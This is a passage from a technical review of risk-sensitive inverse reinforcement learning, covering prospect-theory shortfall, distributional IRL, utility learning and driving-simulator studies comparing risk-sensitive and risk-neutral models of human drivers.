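The tree causes this growth, not the nested risk measure. When a problem has a modest number of states, many histories lead to the same state, and the Bellman equation needs only one value per state and time step, so the work grows in proportion to the horizon. But the position and speed of two cars vary continuously, so two histories almost never end in exactly the same state. One way to limit the work is to use fewer plans for the second stage. Singh and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that people plan the more distant future in less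 detail.

### The guarantees that the likelihood method gives up

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the likelihood method no longer guarantees an outer approximation of the envelope and has no proof that its predictions converge. The inferred envelope may be too small in some directions and too large in others, and the result does not show which directions are which.

The method does not guarantee the best fit either. The likelihood is not a concave function of the offsets and weights, so the search can stop at a local maximum. The likelihood also has kinks where a linear program has more than one solution. Singh and colleagues handled these by slightly adjusting the offsets or costs, and they describe these adjustments as heuristics.

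In return, an unusually bold choice makes some envelopes less likely but doesn't rule them out permanently, and later choices can enlarge the estimate again. Singh and colleagues argue that the loss is justified because the method handles a much larger class of problems, and they cite its predictions in the driving simulator.

Research on nested coherent risk between 2024 and 2026 has focused on finding good policies for a risk measure that the designer chooses, as in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) and the method of Han and colleagues. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* comes closer to the inverse problem because it learns from people's preferences. But it uses nested risk to obtain a Bellman equation, and doesn't infer how those people weigh risk over time.

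## Methods that fix the form of the risk attitude in advance

A learner has much less to estimate if it assumes a formula for the demonstrator's risk attitude and fits a few parameters, or if it takes the whole attitude as given. These methods can handle Markov decision processes with many steps, where the tree-based likelihood method would grow too large. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar) fits a value function from prospect theory. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) infers a probability distribution for the cost of each action but leaves the choice of risk measure to the user. Lazzati and Metelli learn a utility function for the total reward. None of the three infers both the cost and the risk attitude.

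| Method | Input | Output | Does it infer a risk attitude? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value function of a chosen shape | Costs, shape of the value function | Parameters of the value function | Yes, within the chosen shape |
| Distributional IRL | Risk measure, prior for the costs | A distribution of costs for each state and action | No |
| Utility learning | Rewards | A utility curve over total reward | Yes, if expected utility is the right model |

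### Shortfall risk

Ratliff and Mazumdar model a person as someone who learns from surprises. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the person's current estimate of the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. After a step that costs $c$ and leads to state $s'$, the surprise, or temporal difference, is

$$\delta=c+\gamma\min_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a).$$

A positive $\delta$ means the outcome was worse than estimated. Ordinary Q-learning adjusts the estimate by a small multiple of $\delta$ and settles where $\delta$ averages zero, which makes $Q$ an expected cost. The risk-sensitive version uses $\ell(\delta)$ in place of $\delta$, where $\ell$ is an increasing function, so it settles where $\mathbb{E}[\ell(\delta)]=0$. If $\ell$ magnifies positive values of $\delta$ relative to negative ones, the estimate ends up above the expected cost.

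The shape that Ratliff and Mazumdar take from prospect theory is, in terms of costs,

$$\ell(\delta)=\begin{cases}k_L\,\delta^{\zeta_L} & \text{if }\delta>0,\\ -k_G\,(-\delta)^{\zeta_G} & \text{if }\delta\le0.\end{cases}$$

A person with $k_L>k_G$ is loss-averse. Exponents below one mean that the person reacts less than proportionally to large surprises.

For a single uncertain cost $Z$, the estimate converges to the number $m$ that solves $\mathbb{E}[\ell(Z-m)]=0$, which is a utility-based shortfall. It can be thought of as the amount of money to set aside in advance so that the weighted pleasure of having some left over offsets the weighted pain of falling short. For example, the fast road from the first section costs 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. For a person with $k_L=2$ and $k_G=1$, if both exponents are 1, then $0.1\times2(10-m)=0.9m$, so $m=1.82$. If both exponents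 are 0.5, then $m=0.47$.

Every shortfall is monotone and translation invariant, and it is convex if $\ell$ is convex. It is generally not positively homogeneous, because scaling the costs moves them to a different part of the curve $\ell$. For example, $\ell(\delta)=e^{\theta\delta}-1$ gives entropic risk, which is not positively homogeneous. The exception is an $\ell$ made of two straight lines that meet at zero, with the steeper line for losses. The resulting shortfall is coherent, and in the example it rises from 1.82 to 18.2 if the fast road's cost rises from 10 to 100.

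With both exponents at 0.5, the prospect-theory shape gives a shortfall that is positively homogeneous but not subadditive. The fast road's shortfall is 0.47, which is below its expected cost of 1, and a coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of the cost can never fall below the expected cost. Ratliff and Mazumdar state that every continuous, strictly increasing value function gives a convex measure, but this one does not. The abstract of the 2020 journal version of *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* makes the stronger claim that the measures are coherent.

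"Loss" also has a different meaning here than in prospect theory, where it is usually an outcome worse than the person's present position. Here it is an outcome worse than the person's own valuation of the gamble, which changes with the stakes. A certain gift of $10 raises every outcome and the valuation equally, so it can't change this person's choices, although it did change the choices of the loss-averse person who refused the $10 coin toss.

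### Computing the gradient

The learner knows the costs and assumes that the demonstrator chooses actions by the Boltzmann model, with $Q$ as the cost. It then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the value function to make the observed actions more likely. For this it needs to know how $Q$ changes with $\theta$, but $Q$ has no explicit formula. It is the fixed point of the map

$$(TQ)(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\eta\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_\theta(\delta)],$$

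where $\eta$ is a step size.

Suppose that the slope of $\ell$ always lies between $\varepsilon$ and $L$, and that $\eta$ is at most 1 and at most $1/L$. If one applies $T$ to two different tables of $Q$-values, the largest gap between them shrinks to at most $1-\eta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ of its previous size. A map like this, called a contraction, has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application leads to it from any starting table. Differentiating the fixed-point equation gives an equation for the slopes $\varphi=\partial Q/\partial\theta$:

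$$\mathbb{E}\big[\partial_\theta\ell_\theta(\delta)+\ell_\theta'(\delta)\big(\gamma\,\varphi(s',a^*)-\varphi(s,a)\big)\big]=0,$$

where $a^*$ is the best action in $s'$. The corresponding map for $\varphi$ is also a contraction, so the learner can find the slopes by the same repeated substitution. The result holds for almost all parameter values.

The guaranteed speed depends on how much the slope of $\ell$ varies. With $\gamma=0.95$, the gap halves within 14 rounds if $\ell$ is a straight line. If the flattest part of $\ell$ is a tenth as steep as the steepest part, the bound grows to 139 rounds. A prospect-theory curve with exponents below one is infinitely steep at zero, so no positive step size satisfies the condition. Ratliff and Mazumdar therefore add a small constant inside the powers to keep the slope finite, and extend the proof to this modified curve for bounded costs.

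### Tests with simulated demonstrators

The first test was a grid world in which each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.93. With 1,000 trajectories and the right form of value function, the learned policy differed from the true one by less than 0.05 in total variation distance, meaning that, averaged over the grid, it misplaced less than 5 per cent of the probability. The error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trajectories, as the theory predicts.

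In a more demanding test, the learner assumed the wrong form. The demonstrator had a prospect-theory value function, and the learner saw 10,000 trajectories. The average distance was 0.015 when the learner fitted a prospect-theory curve and 0.054 when it fitted an exponential one. Even the exponential learner reproduced the demonstrator's most likely path. But Ratliff and Mazumdar measured both distances in the grid that supplied the data, and a wrong form is likely to do more harm in a new environment.

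The distances are also between policies rather than parameters. Doubling both $k_L$ and $k_G$ does not change the solution of $\mathbb{E}[\ell(\delta)]=0$, so only their ratio can be inferred from choices.

For the other test, Ratliff and Mazumdar used real travel times and surge prices for a 5 a.m. trip in Washington, D.C. At each step, a passenger sees a price multiplier between 1.0 and 2.2 and either takes the ride or waits, while the satisfaction from the trip declines. The learned policies were within 0.013 of the true ones on average. The passengers were simulated, so the test provides no evidence that real passengers react to surprises in this way.

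### Is a fixed form a serious drawback?

Singh and colleagues object that the approach fixes the form of the risk attitude in advance and must solve the demonstrator's planning problem again at every step of the search. The exponential learner's larger error supports the first objection. But coherent risk measures can't represent a person who accepts the stated odds and still gambles to avoid a certain loss, while a value function with exponents below one can.

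The computational objection holds for single decisions, where the coherent approach needs only one linear program per choice. For several disturbances in a row, however, Singh and colleagues also solve a planning problem at every step of the search. They also fix the directions of the envelope's faces in advance, although this is much less restrictive than a four-parameter formula.

Majumdar and colleagues estimate the cost weights and the envelope separately, so it is hard to accept Ratliff and Mazumdar's complaint that the coherent approach does not distinguish the reward from the decision-making model. Ratliff and Mazumdar's case for interpretability is more convincing. If gains and losses are each valued linearly, a ratio $k_L/k_G$ of 2 means that bad surprises count twice as much as good ones, which is easier to explain to a policymaker than the corners of a polytope.

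### A distribution of costs for each action

Wu and colleagues note that the same action in the same state can have different costs. For example, a robot that grips a fragile object may or may not break it. Most IRL methods infer a single cost for each state and action, whereas distributional IRL infers a probability distribution over costs. The demonstrations record only states and actions, not costs.

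Matching average costs can't reveal the spread of these distributions. Suppose that, under the learner's current guess, the demonstrator's total cost is always 2, while the learner's own policy costs 0 or 4 with equal probability. The averages are equal, so a method that matches averages has nothing to correct. Wu and colleagues instead ask for first-order stochastic dominance, which requires the demonstrator to do at least as well at every quantile. They penalise violations by

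$$\int_0^1\max\big\{F_E^{-1}(u)-F_\pi^{-1}(u),\,0\big\}\,du,$$

where $F_E^{-1}(u)$ and $F_\pi^{-1}(u)$ are the $u$-quantiles of the demonstrator's and the learner's total costs. In the example, the demonstrator is worse by 2 over the better half of outcomes and is not worse over the other half, so the penalty is 1.

The learner alternates between improving its policy and revising the cost distributions to reduce the penalty while keeping them close to a prior. Ideally, the policy update would concentrate on the quantiles where dominance fails, but Wu and colleagues found this intractable. They instead use a distortion risk measure that the user chooses before the run and keeps fixed, by default CVaR at level 0.05. The method therefore doesn't infer how cautious the demonstrator is, and they leave learning the risk measure from demonstrations to future work.

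The choice of risk measure affects what the learner infers about costs. Suppose a demonstrator who uses CVaR at level 0.25 faces an action whose cost is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The demonstrator values it at 2.27, which is the mean plus 1.27 standard deviations. A learner that knows the mean but assumes level 0.05, where CVaR adds 2.06 standard deviations, would infer a standard deviation of 0.62 from the same valuation. This error is similar to the wrong crash cost that came from assuming risk neutrality. Wu and colleagues report that their results are not sensitive to the risk measure, provided that it is not too far from the demonstrator's actual preference, but a user who doesn't know that preference can't check this condition.

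Wu and colleagues prove that the number of iterations needed to bring the average squared gradient of the cost-learning objective below $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes about four times as many iterations. The proof assumes bounded costs, cost distributions that change smoothly with their parameters, and an exact solution of each policy update. It guarantees that the search approaches a point where the objective is flat, but it doesn't guarantee that the inferred costs are right. The proof applies the risk measure separately at each step, while the algorithm applies it to the estimated distribution of the total cost, and the resulting risk values can differ widely.

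### What distributional IRL recovered

In a five-by-five grid, a simulated risk-averse demonstrator could go to a reliable goal or to one whose reward had a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. It chose the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. Distributional IRL found both goals and the variance at the uncertain one. Bayesian IRL, which infers a distribution over rewards but matches only averages, recovered the means reasonably well but missed the variance. Distributional IRL had an advantage because it correctly assumed that the demonstrator was risk-averse.

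Wu and colleagues also analysed 159 recorded behaviour sequences from mice exploring an arena without explicit rewards. They divided the behaviour into ten types, such as grooming and sniffing, and compared the inferred rewards with dopamine measured in the brain at the same time. The correlation between average inferred reward and average dopamine level was around 0.3, so one accounts for roughly 9 per cent of the variance in the other. With a skewed reward distribution, the method matched the shape of the dopamine distribution better than Bayesian IRL did. This supports the idea of random rewards, but the study had no independent measure of the animals' risk attitude to compare with the assumed one.

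The largest tests used robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Wu and colleagues added rare penalties for risky movement. The HalfCheetah robot, for example, had a one-in-ten chance of losing 70 points whenever it exceeded a speed limit. The researchers trained demonstrators to optimise CVaR and gave each learner ten trajectories. The table shows average total rewards over five runs, so higher is better.

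| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional IRL | 3,469 | 886 | 1,526 |
| Behaviour cloning (copies actions directly) | 2,828 | 346 | 1,321 |
| ValueDICE (risk-neutral) | 1,259 | 260 | 798 |
| Offline ML-IRL (risk-neutral) | 826 | 192 | 240 |
| Demonstrator | 3,540 | 892 | 1,478 |

Distributional IRL nearly matched the demonstrator on two robots and slightly exceeded it on the third. But it used a risk-averse measure for risk-averse demonstrators, while two of the methods it was compared with assumed risk neutrality, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of learning cost distributions. A separate HalfCheetah test is more informative about that benefit. Scores were scaled so that the worst variant got 0 and the full method got 1. Replacing the dominance penalty with matched averages lowered the score to 0.22, even though that variant kept the random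 rewards and the model of the whole return distribution.

On the standard versions of the tasks, where rewards are deterministic, distributional IRL did best on Hopper and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah it scored 7,779, while Offline ML-IRL scored 11,231 with more data. When distributional IRL was given the same amount of data as Offline ML-IRL, it scored 11,239.

### Learning a utility function for the total

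In Lazzati and Metelli's model, a policy $\pi$ that ends with a total reward of $y$ with probability $\eta^\pi(y)$ has an expected utility of

$$\sum_y\eta^\pi(y)\,U(y),$$

which is linear in the unknown utility function $U$. Since the demonstrator's policy must do at least as well as any other, each alternative policy gives a linear inequality that every utility function in the feasible set must satisfy.

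As with the CVaR of a total cost, the planner has to keep track of the running total. In one of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, which has four steps and a utility scale from 0 to 4, the best policy that ignores past rewards falls 0.5 short of the optimum. The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so Lazzati and Metelli round the rewards to a grid to keep it manageable.

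Lazzati and Metelli prove that using the wrong utility function from the feasible set can lead to significant errors even in the environment where the demonstrations were collected. In one example, a policy can be arbitrarily close to optimal under one feasible utility function and still fall at least 1 unit of expected utility short of optimal under another. A robot that imitates a person by almost optimising an inferred utility function may therefore do badly by that person's standards. In another example, two feasible utility functions give the same policy values that differ by 1, so using the wrong one can produce a wrong assessment of how good a plan is for the person.

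They propose two algorithms, which can both combine demonstrations from $N$ environments. CATY-UL tests a candidate utility function. In each environment, it estimates how much less expected utility the demonstrator gets than the best policy for that candidate, and it accepts the candidate if the sum of these differences is small enough. TRACTOR-UL searches for a utility function that fits the demonstrations. It computes the best policy for its current guess, then raises the utility of total rewards that the demonstrator reaches more often than this policy and lowers the utility of those the demonstrator reaches less often. It then replaces the result with the nearest non-decreasing function whose slope is at most $L$.

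Up to logarithmic factors, testing one candidate to within $\epsilon$ takes a number of demonstrations per environment proportional to $N^2H^2/\epsilon^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps. The bound for testing many candidates with the same data is proportional to $N^4H^4L^2/\epsilon^4$, so halving the error requires 16 times as many demonstrations rather than four times as many. This second bound also applies to TRACTOR-UL, whose guarantee requires that one utility function make the demonstrator exactly optimal in every environment. Both algorithms must be able to sample the outcome of any action in any state.

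The human data come from the 15 laboratory members who described what they would do in a five-step problem. At each step, they could take a safe payment, take double the payment at the risk of dropping to a lower pay level, or forgo payment for a one-in-three chance of moving up. For several utility functions, Lazzati and Metelli calculated the share of achievable expected utility that each person's answers would lose. The average was 28 per cent for a risk-neutral function, 13 per cent for a risk-averse one (the square root) and 45 per cent for a risk-seeking one (the square). For two participants, every utility function fitted almost perfectly, so their answers were very weak evidence of their risk attitude.

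Lazzati and Metelli also measured each person's utility function with single gambles, asking what chance of winning €5,000 would be as good as a smaller sum for certain. The average loss with these individual curves was 22 per cent, and using the same square root for everyone gave a lower loss for 12 of the 15 participants. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people could not apply their single-gamble preferences to a five-step problem, and that the square root may suit this particular problem unusually well. The participants stated their choices without playing for the money. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a risk attitude measured in simple gambles will predict what someone does over several steps.

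## The driving-simulator experiments

The main evidence that coherent risk measures help predict people's behavior comes from two studies of a driving game, each with ten participants. Participants follow a computer-controlled car, which the researchers describe as an "erratic driver", as closely as possible without hitting it. A short gap risks a collision if the leader slows down, so the gap a person keeps depends on how seriously they take that possibility. In both studies, the researchers fitted a risk-sensitive model (RS-IRL) and a risk-neutral one (RN-IRL) to about a minute of each person's driving, then compared how well the two models predicted another minute.

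### Two versions of the game

In the first study, Majumdar and colleagues gave participants a joystick that set their car's speed directly. Every two seconds, the simulator drew one of the leader's five settings at random. The leader held its normal speed of 20 metres per second with probability 0.65, drifted to one side with probability 0.2 and to the other with probability 0.1, sped up by 5 metres per second with probability 0.025, and slowed by 7.5 metres per second with probability 0.025. One bar on the screen showed a score based on the gap between the cars, and another counted down to the next draw. Participants knew that overtaking the leader would bring "significant penalties".

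In the second study, Singh and colleagues used a commercial driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Every 1.5 seconds, the lead car did nothing, accelerated or braked with probability 0.3 each, or changed lanes with probability 0.1.

| | Joystick study | Steering-wheel study |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the leader slows down at a draw | 0.025 | 0.3 |
| Practice behind a random leader before the recording | One minute | None described |
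| Test data for each person | 30 periods of 2 seconds | 51 segments of 1.5 seconds |
| Disturbances the model looks ahead to | One | Two |
| Fitting method | Linear programs that cut down the envelope | Maximum likelihood |

Participants in both studies knew which actions the leader could take and how often it would draw one, but they were not told the probabilities. In the joystick study they had little chance to learn these probabilities, because there was a 47 per cent chance that the leader would never slow down in the 30 draws of the practice minute.

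### How well the two models predicted

For the joystick study, the table shows the average error in predicting the gap. The error for one period, in metres, is the square root of the summed squared errors over its 0.1-second steps. Dividing by about 4.5 gives the typical error at a single step.

| Participant | RS-IRL | RN-IRL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
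| 5 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 11.6 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Mean | 5.85 | 5.96 |

RS-IRL had a lower error than RN-IRL for eight of the ten participants, by about 30 per cent in the best case. For three of those eight, the difference was 0.3 or less. For participant 9, RS-IRL had twice the error of RN-IRL, which nearly cancels the gains from the other participants. Without participant 9, the mean error is 5.2 for RS-IRL and 6.0 for RN-IRL.

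Majumdar and colleagues found that participant 9's inferred envelope covered almost the whole simplex, and suggested that this person needed more training data. When the data rule out so little, the method predicts that a person will plan for nearly the worst case. Assuming risk neutrality instead would have halved the error for this participant. A user could anticipate the problem, because an envelope that fills the simplex is a sign that the method has learned very little.

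The errors in predicting sideways position were about the same for both models, as Majumdar and colleagues had expected, because the danger lay ahead.

For the steering-wheel study, Singh and colleagues report the percentage by which RS-IRL reduced the error of RN-IRL. (The participant numbers refer to different people from those in the first table.)

| Participant | Gap | Relative forward speed | Sideways position |
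|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 23.1 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | −2.7 |
| 4 | 2.6 | −0.3 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| 7 | 3.9 | 8.1 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 9.7 | 10.5 | 7.3 |
| 9 | 18.6 | 17.1 | 16.3 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 21.4 |
| Mean | 10.6 | 11.4 | 11.0 |

RS-IRL predicted the gap better than RN-IRL for all ten people, and the kind of failure seen with participant 9 did not recur. One likely reason is that the leader braked far more often, about 12 times per minute on average, compared with less than one slowdown per minute in the joystick study. The comparison was also fair to RN-IRL in that Singh and colleagues used the version that looked ahead to two disturbances, which did better than the version that looked ahead to one.

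The sideways improvements in the last column of the table are harder to explain. Singh and colleagues consider them less important, since the errors were only 0.19 to 0.42 metres under either model and the danger came mainly from changes in the leader's speed. But on average, sideways predictions improved by about the same percentage as predictions of the gap. They should have improved less if attitudes to that danger were the whole reason for RS-IRL's advantage. This may be partly because each candidate plan in the model fixes the steering and the acceleration together, so a better prediction of braking also changes the predicted steering.

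The improvement may also come from less random predictions. Both models give a probability to every candidate plan, and the reported error is an average weighted by those probabilities. A model that spreads its probability widely therefore has a high error even if its most likely plan is the right one. Worst-case costs can differ more between plans than average costs do, which makes the Boltzmann probabilities more concentrated for the same $\beta$. The maximum-likelihood fit estimates the cost weights and the envelope but not $\beta$. Fitting $\beta$ separately for each model would show how much of the 10.6 per cent improvement comes from concentration alone.

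### Three drivers and their envelopes

Singh and colleagues describe three participants in detail. Participant 2 stayed about six car lengths (roughly 25 metres) behind the leader and often slowed down before the leader did anything. The inferred envelope puts the probability of braking between about 0.5 and 0.85, although the true figure is 0.3, and puts the probability of acceleration in a low, narrow range.

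RS-IRL's predictions for this driver were 22 per cent better on average, but RN-IRL did much better in four segments. In these, RS-IRL predicted acceleration or braking that was too weak, or braking that came one segment too early. Singh and colleagues attribute the weak predictions to slight overfitting and the early braking to an envelope that more data would have narrowed. In all four segments, the cars were five or six lengths apart and little was at stake. When the gap fell below four lengths and a collision became a real possibility, RS-IRL gave a probability of about 0.89 to the braking that followed. RN-IRL spread its probability over many plans, and the most likely ones closed the gap further.

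Participant 5's envelope is almost the reverse, with a very low probability for braking and a wide range for acceleration. RS-IRL again did better, by about 13 per cent. Singh and colleagues say that uncertainty about the leader's acceleration led this driver to brake pre-emptively to keep a safe distance. This explanation is hard to follow, because someone who thinks the leader will hardly ever brake has less reason to slow down in advance, and when the leader's braking is the main danger, this envelope puts the risk below the true expected cost. On this evidence, participant 5 could be an optimist about other drivers, or the fit could have divided the behaviour wrongly between the envelope and the cost weights.

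Participant 4 stayed about three car lengths behind. The risk envelope is small and not skewed in any particular direction, and the two models predicted about equally well. This is a useful check on the method, since a flexible model could have fitted a risk attitude to a driver whose behavior can be explained without one.

The joystick study found a similar contrast. Participant 1 dropped back sharply just before each draw and closed up afterwards, and this participant's inferred envelope consists almost entirely of distributions in which the leader is likely to slow down. Participant 8 stayed close throughout, and the envelope inferred for this participant contains only distributions in which the leader is very unlikely to slow down.

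### The fitted cost weights

If a risk-neutral model accounts for caution by changing the cost function, its fitted cost weights should differ from those of the risk-sensitive model. Singh and colleagues report four of the six weights for participants 2 and 5. The first feature penalises a gap of less than 2.5 metres, when the cars are about to collide, and the second penalises a gap of more than 2.5 metres.

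| Feature | Participant 2, RS-IRL | Participant 2, RN-IRL | Participant 5, RS-IRL | Participant 5, RN-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too close | 0.092 | 0.047 | 0.075 | 0.188 |
| Too far back | 0.517 | 0.559 | 0.635 | 0.231 |
| Difference in speed | 0.099 | 0.105 | 0.186 | 0.317 |
| Change in acceleration | 0.235 | 0.233 | 0.056 | 0.062 |

Singh and colleagues use these figures to argue that adjusting the costs can't replace a risk measure. For participant 2, the cost weights are "extremely similar" under the two models, but the predictions are much better with a risk measure. For participant 5, both the weights and the risk measure had to change.

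Participant 5's weights look like the predicted misreading. The risk-neutral model puts 2.5 times as much weight on being too close as RS-IRL does, and almost two thirds less on being too far back. For Participant 2, who kept the longest distance of the three, the risk-neutral model instead halves the weight on being too close, from 0.092 to 0.047. This difference may not be meaningful, because Participant 2's choices contain very little information about that weight. The feature for being too close is zero at any gap above 2.5 metres, and a driver who stays 25 metres back rarely considers a plan that ends so near the leader.

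The same problem makes the weights an unreliable measure of this participant's values. The RS-IRL weights assign a cost of about 0.37 per time step to a gap of 25 metres, the participant's normal following distance, but only about 0.17 to a gap of zero, where the cars have already collided. The inferred cost function can still predict well, because each prediction starts from the car's actual position and covers only the next 1.5 seconds. But it would be a poor guide for a robot that took over the driving, because it misrepresents what the user wants to avoid.

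### Caution or wrong beliefs?

RN-IRL had to use the leader's true probabilities, which the researchers never told the participants. RS-IRL could place the envelope anywhere in the simplex, so unlike RN-IRL, it could represent a person who plans for the worst of several distributions or a person who has the odds wrong.

Participant 2's envelope suggests that the second advantage mattered. CVaR and the other spectral measures always keep the true distribution inside the envelope, so none of them could produce a lower limit of 0.5 when the true probability is 0.3. However, a risk-neutral driver who believed the leader brakes 70 per cent of the time might behave much the same way.

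Some evidence suggests that beliefs don't explain everything. All the participants in the steering-wheel study followed a leader that made the same sequence of manoeuvres, yet participants 2 and 5 reached nearly opposite views of braking. Someone who counted about 40 draws accurately would also rarely estimate a probability of 0.3 as above 0.5. But people bring expectations to a driving game, and the minute used for fitting seems to have been the first in which the leader behaved randomly. Each driver's prior view of erratic drivers could have strongly affected how they drove in that minute.

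Participants may also have misjudged the size of an event. RS-IRL still underestimated how far participant 1 in the joystick study would drop back. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that this person, who had rarely seen the leader slow down, may have overestimated how much it slowed down. They propose adding an imaginary slower setting to the model. This might improve the fit, but it would also add another possible explanation for the same behaviour.

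The experiments lack a comparison with a risk-neutral model that learns the driver's beliefs. In the steering-wheel study, this model would add three free probabilities to the neutral model, whereas eight limits define the risk envelope. If it predicted as well as RS-IRL, the experiment would give no reason to think that the drivers were averse to risk or ambiguity. If RS-IRL still predicted better, that difference would be much stronger evidence for a risk envelope than the published difference.

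The game suits this test because the worst outcome depends on the driver's position. For a driver close behind the leader, it is the leader braking, but for one who has fallen behind, it may be the leader speeding away. As in the overtaking example, the odds would change from one situation to the other under a wide envelope but not under a fixed belief. Singh and colleagues published their data and code, so the test wouldn't require new participants. A new experiment could also tell half of the participants the true odds.

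### How much a minute of driving can show

Neither study reports confidence intervals for its comparisons, but counting the participants for whom RS-IRL won gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. If the two models were equally good, RS-IRL would win for at least eight out of ten participants about 5 per cent of the time, and for all ten about 0.1 per cent of the time. The steering-wheel result is therefore hard to explain by chance in the choice of participants. It could still depend partly on the choice of manoeuvres, since everyone drove behind the same test sequence.

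The comparison uses a different minute of driving from the one used for training, which makes RS-IRL's extra parameters less of a concern. They would guarantee at least as good a fit on the training minute, but overfitting would worsen predictions on the test minute. The test minute had the same car, road, type of leader and odds as the training minute, so it can't show whether the results carry over to other conditions. The main argument for separating the cost from the risk measure was that a person may bring one of them to a new task, but neither experiment gave participants a new task.

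Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the cost features by hand, as most IRL researchers do, and that larger problems would require learning them. They also note that their leader ignored the participant. On a real road, the leader may speed up because someone is following too closely, and the follower may drive in a way meant to influence the leader, so the leader's behaviour is no longer an independent random event. Majumdar and colleagues add that their participants, unlike real drivers, knew exactly when the leader would act, and say they plan to extend the model to uncertain timing.

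### Later tests

Few later studies infer a coherent risk measure from people controlling a vehicle or robot. Majumdar and colleagues planned to study drone pilots in cluttered spaces, and Singh and colleagues planned tests on an autonomous car, but published results from either are hard to find.

The closest follow-up is the human experiment in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Participants used a steering wheel and pedals to follow a car in a single lane in the open-source simulator CARLA. Every four seconds, the lead car kept its speed, accelerated or braked, with published probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4. These add up to 1.1, so at least one is a misprint. Chen and colleagues show the envelope of one participant, whom they call risk-seeking. In one period, this person kept up a high speed for about four seconds while the gap closed rapidly, and that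 single choice set the main boundary of the envelope. Chen and colleagues don't compare their model with a risk-neutral one, so it is unclear whether the envelope improved the predictions.

Chen and colleagues also chose not to compare separate runs by the same person, because participants changed their driving style between runs to "do better". This casts some doubt on the earlier studies, which assume that a person's risk attitude stays the same between the training and test data.

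*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reuses the game to train artificial drivers to minimise CVaR. In its version, the leader makes an emergency brake with probability 0.002. Its method lowered the CVaR of the cost by 28 per cent compared with the baselines, but the study has no human drivers whose attitude to risk it could infer. *Mathematical Models of Human Drivers Using Artificial Risk Fields* (2022) fits models to six human drivers, but it uses "risk" to mean a quantity attached to each state of the car, not a way of weighing uncertain costs.

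In *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments*, Suresh, Taylor and colleagues (2023) compared CVaR directly with expected risk and prospect theory. They asked 82 people online to imagine shopping during the COVID-19 pandemic and to choose between three routes through a supermarket, where shorter routes carried a higher risk of being coughed on. Over nine choices, the average deviation from people's preferred routes was about 0.4 for expected risk, 0.3 for CVaR and 0.2 for prospect theory, on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that prospect theory describes people best. But they score CVaR by the smaller of two deviations, one for risk-neutral and one for risk-averse choices, and prospect theory by the smallest of those two and a third, for choices insensitive to risk, so prospect theory could not have scored worse than CVaR. The separate deviations for risk-averse and risk-insensitive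 choices were almost the same, which suggests that both kinds of behaviour were common. A coherent measure based on the stated probabilities can't produce risk-seeking choices, so a mixed population of this kind would be a problem for it.

Researchers have continued trying to separate values from risk attitudes outside the coherent framework. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated people who compared the actions of a robot moving among pedestrians. A learner that fitted the reward weights and prospect-theory parameters together chose better actions than a simpler one that assumed expected utility when the simulated people followed prospect theory, but did worse when they followed expected utility. Tung and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

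The most realistic recent study, *PATH* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), applies a CVaR-style average to costs learned from people. Its data come from 225 runs in which 15 operators steered a real ground vehicle by remote control over rough hillsides. A neural network trained by maximum entropy IRL predicts five candidate cost maps of the terrain. At each point, the system uses the highest of the five costs for operators classed as conservative, the average of the highest three for neutral operators, and the average of all five for aggressive operators. It also recommends lower speeds to the more cautious groups.

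For a conservative operator whose runs were not used to train the network, the conservative setting was off from the chosen path by 0.15 metres on average, and the aggressive setting by 0.58 metres. For an aggressive operator, the aggressive setting was off by 0.17 metres and the conservative one by 0.61. The settings clearly capture a real difference between these two people, but Meng and colleagues warn against generalising to everyone in either group because only one operator from each was tested.

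The level of caution came from a five-item questionnaire, not from the operators' driving. Suresh and colleagues found no correlation between their participants' answers to a general risk questionnaire and the routes they chose. Meng and colleagues asked about the driving task, which may be why their groups match behaviour more closely. Inferring the level from the 225 runs and comparing it with the answers would have tested both the inference and the questionnaire.

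Much other work on driving uses CVaR only to make the vehicle cautious. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) ranks an autonomous car's possible paths partly by their CVaR. *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) requires a larger safety margin when the car's estimate of another driver's type is less certain. In both, the designers choose how the car weighs risk and don't use CVaR to model how the people around it weigh risk.

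## Copying a demonstrator's tail risk without recovering a cost

A learner that only has to imitate someone needs a policy, and inferring a cost function is an indirect way to get one. Many IRL algorithms solve a complete planning problem at every step of their search, and researchers often judge the result by the policy it produces. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proposed learning the policy directly. The older direct method is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. It tends to need a lot of data, because small errors lead the learner into states that the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes larger errors.

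### A policy and a discriminator

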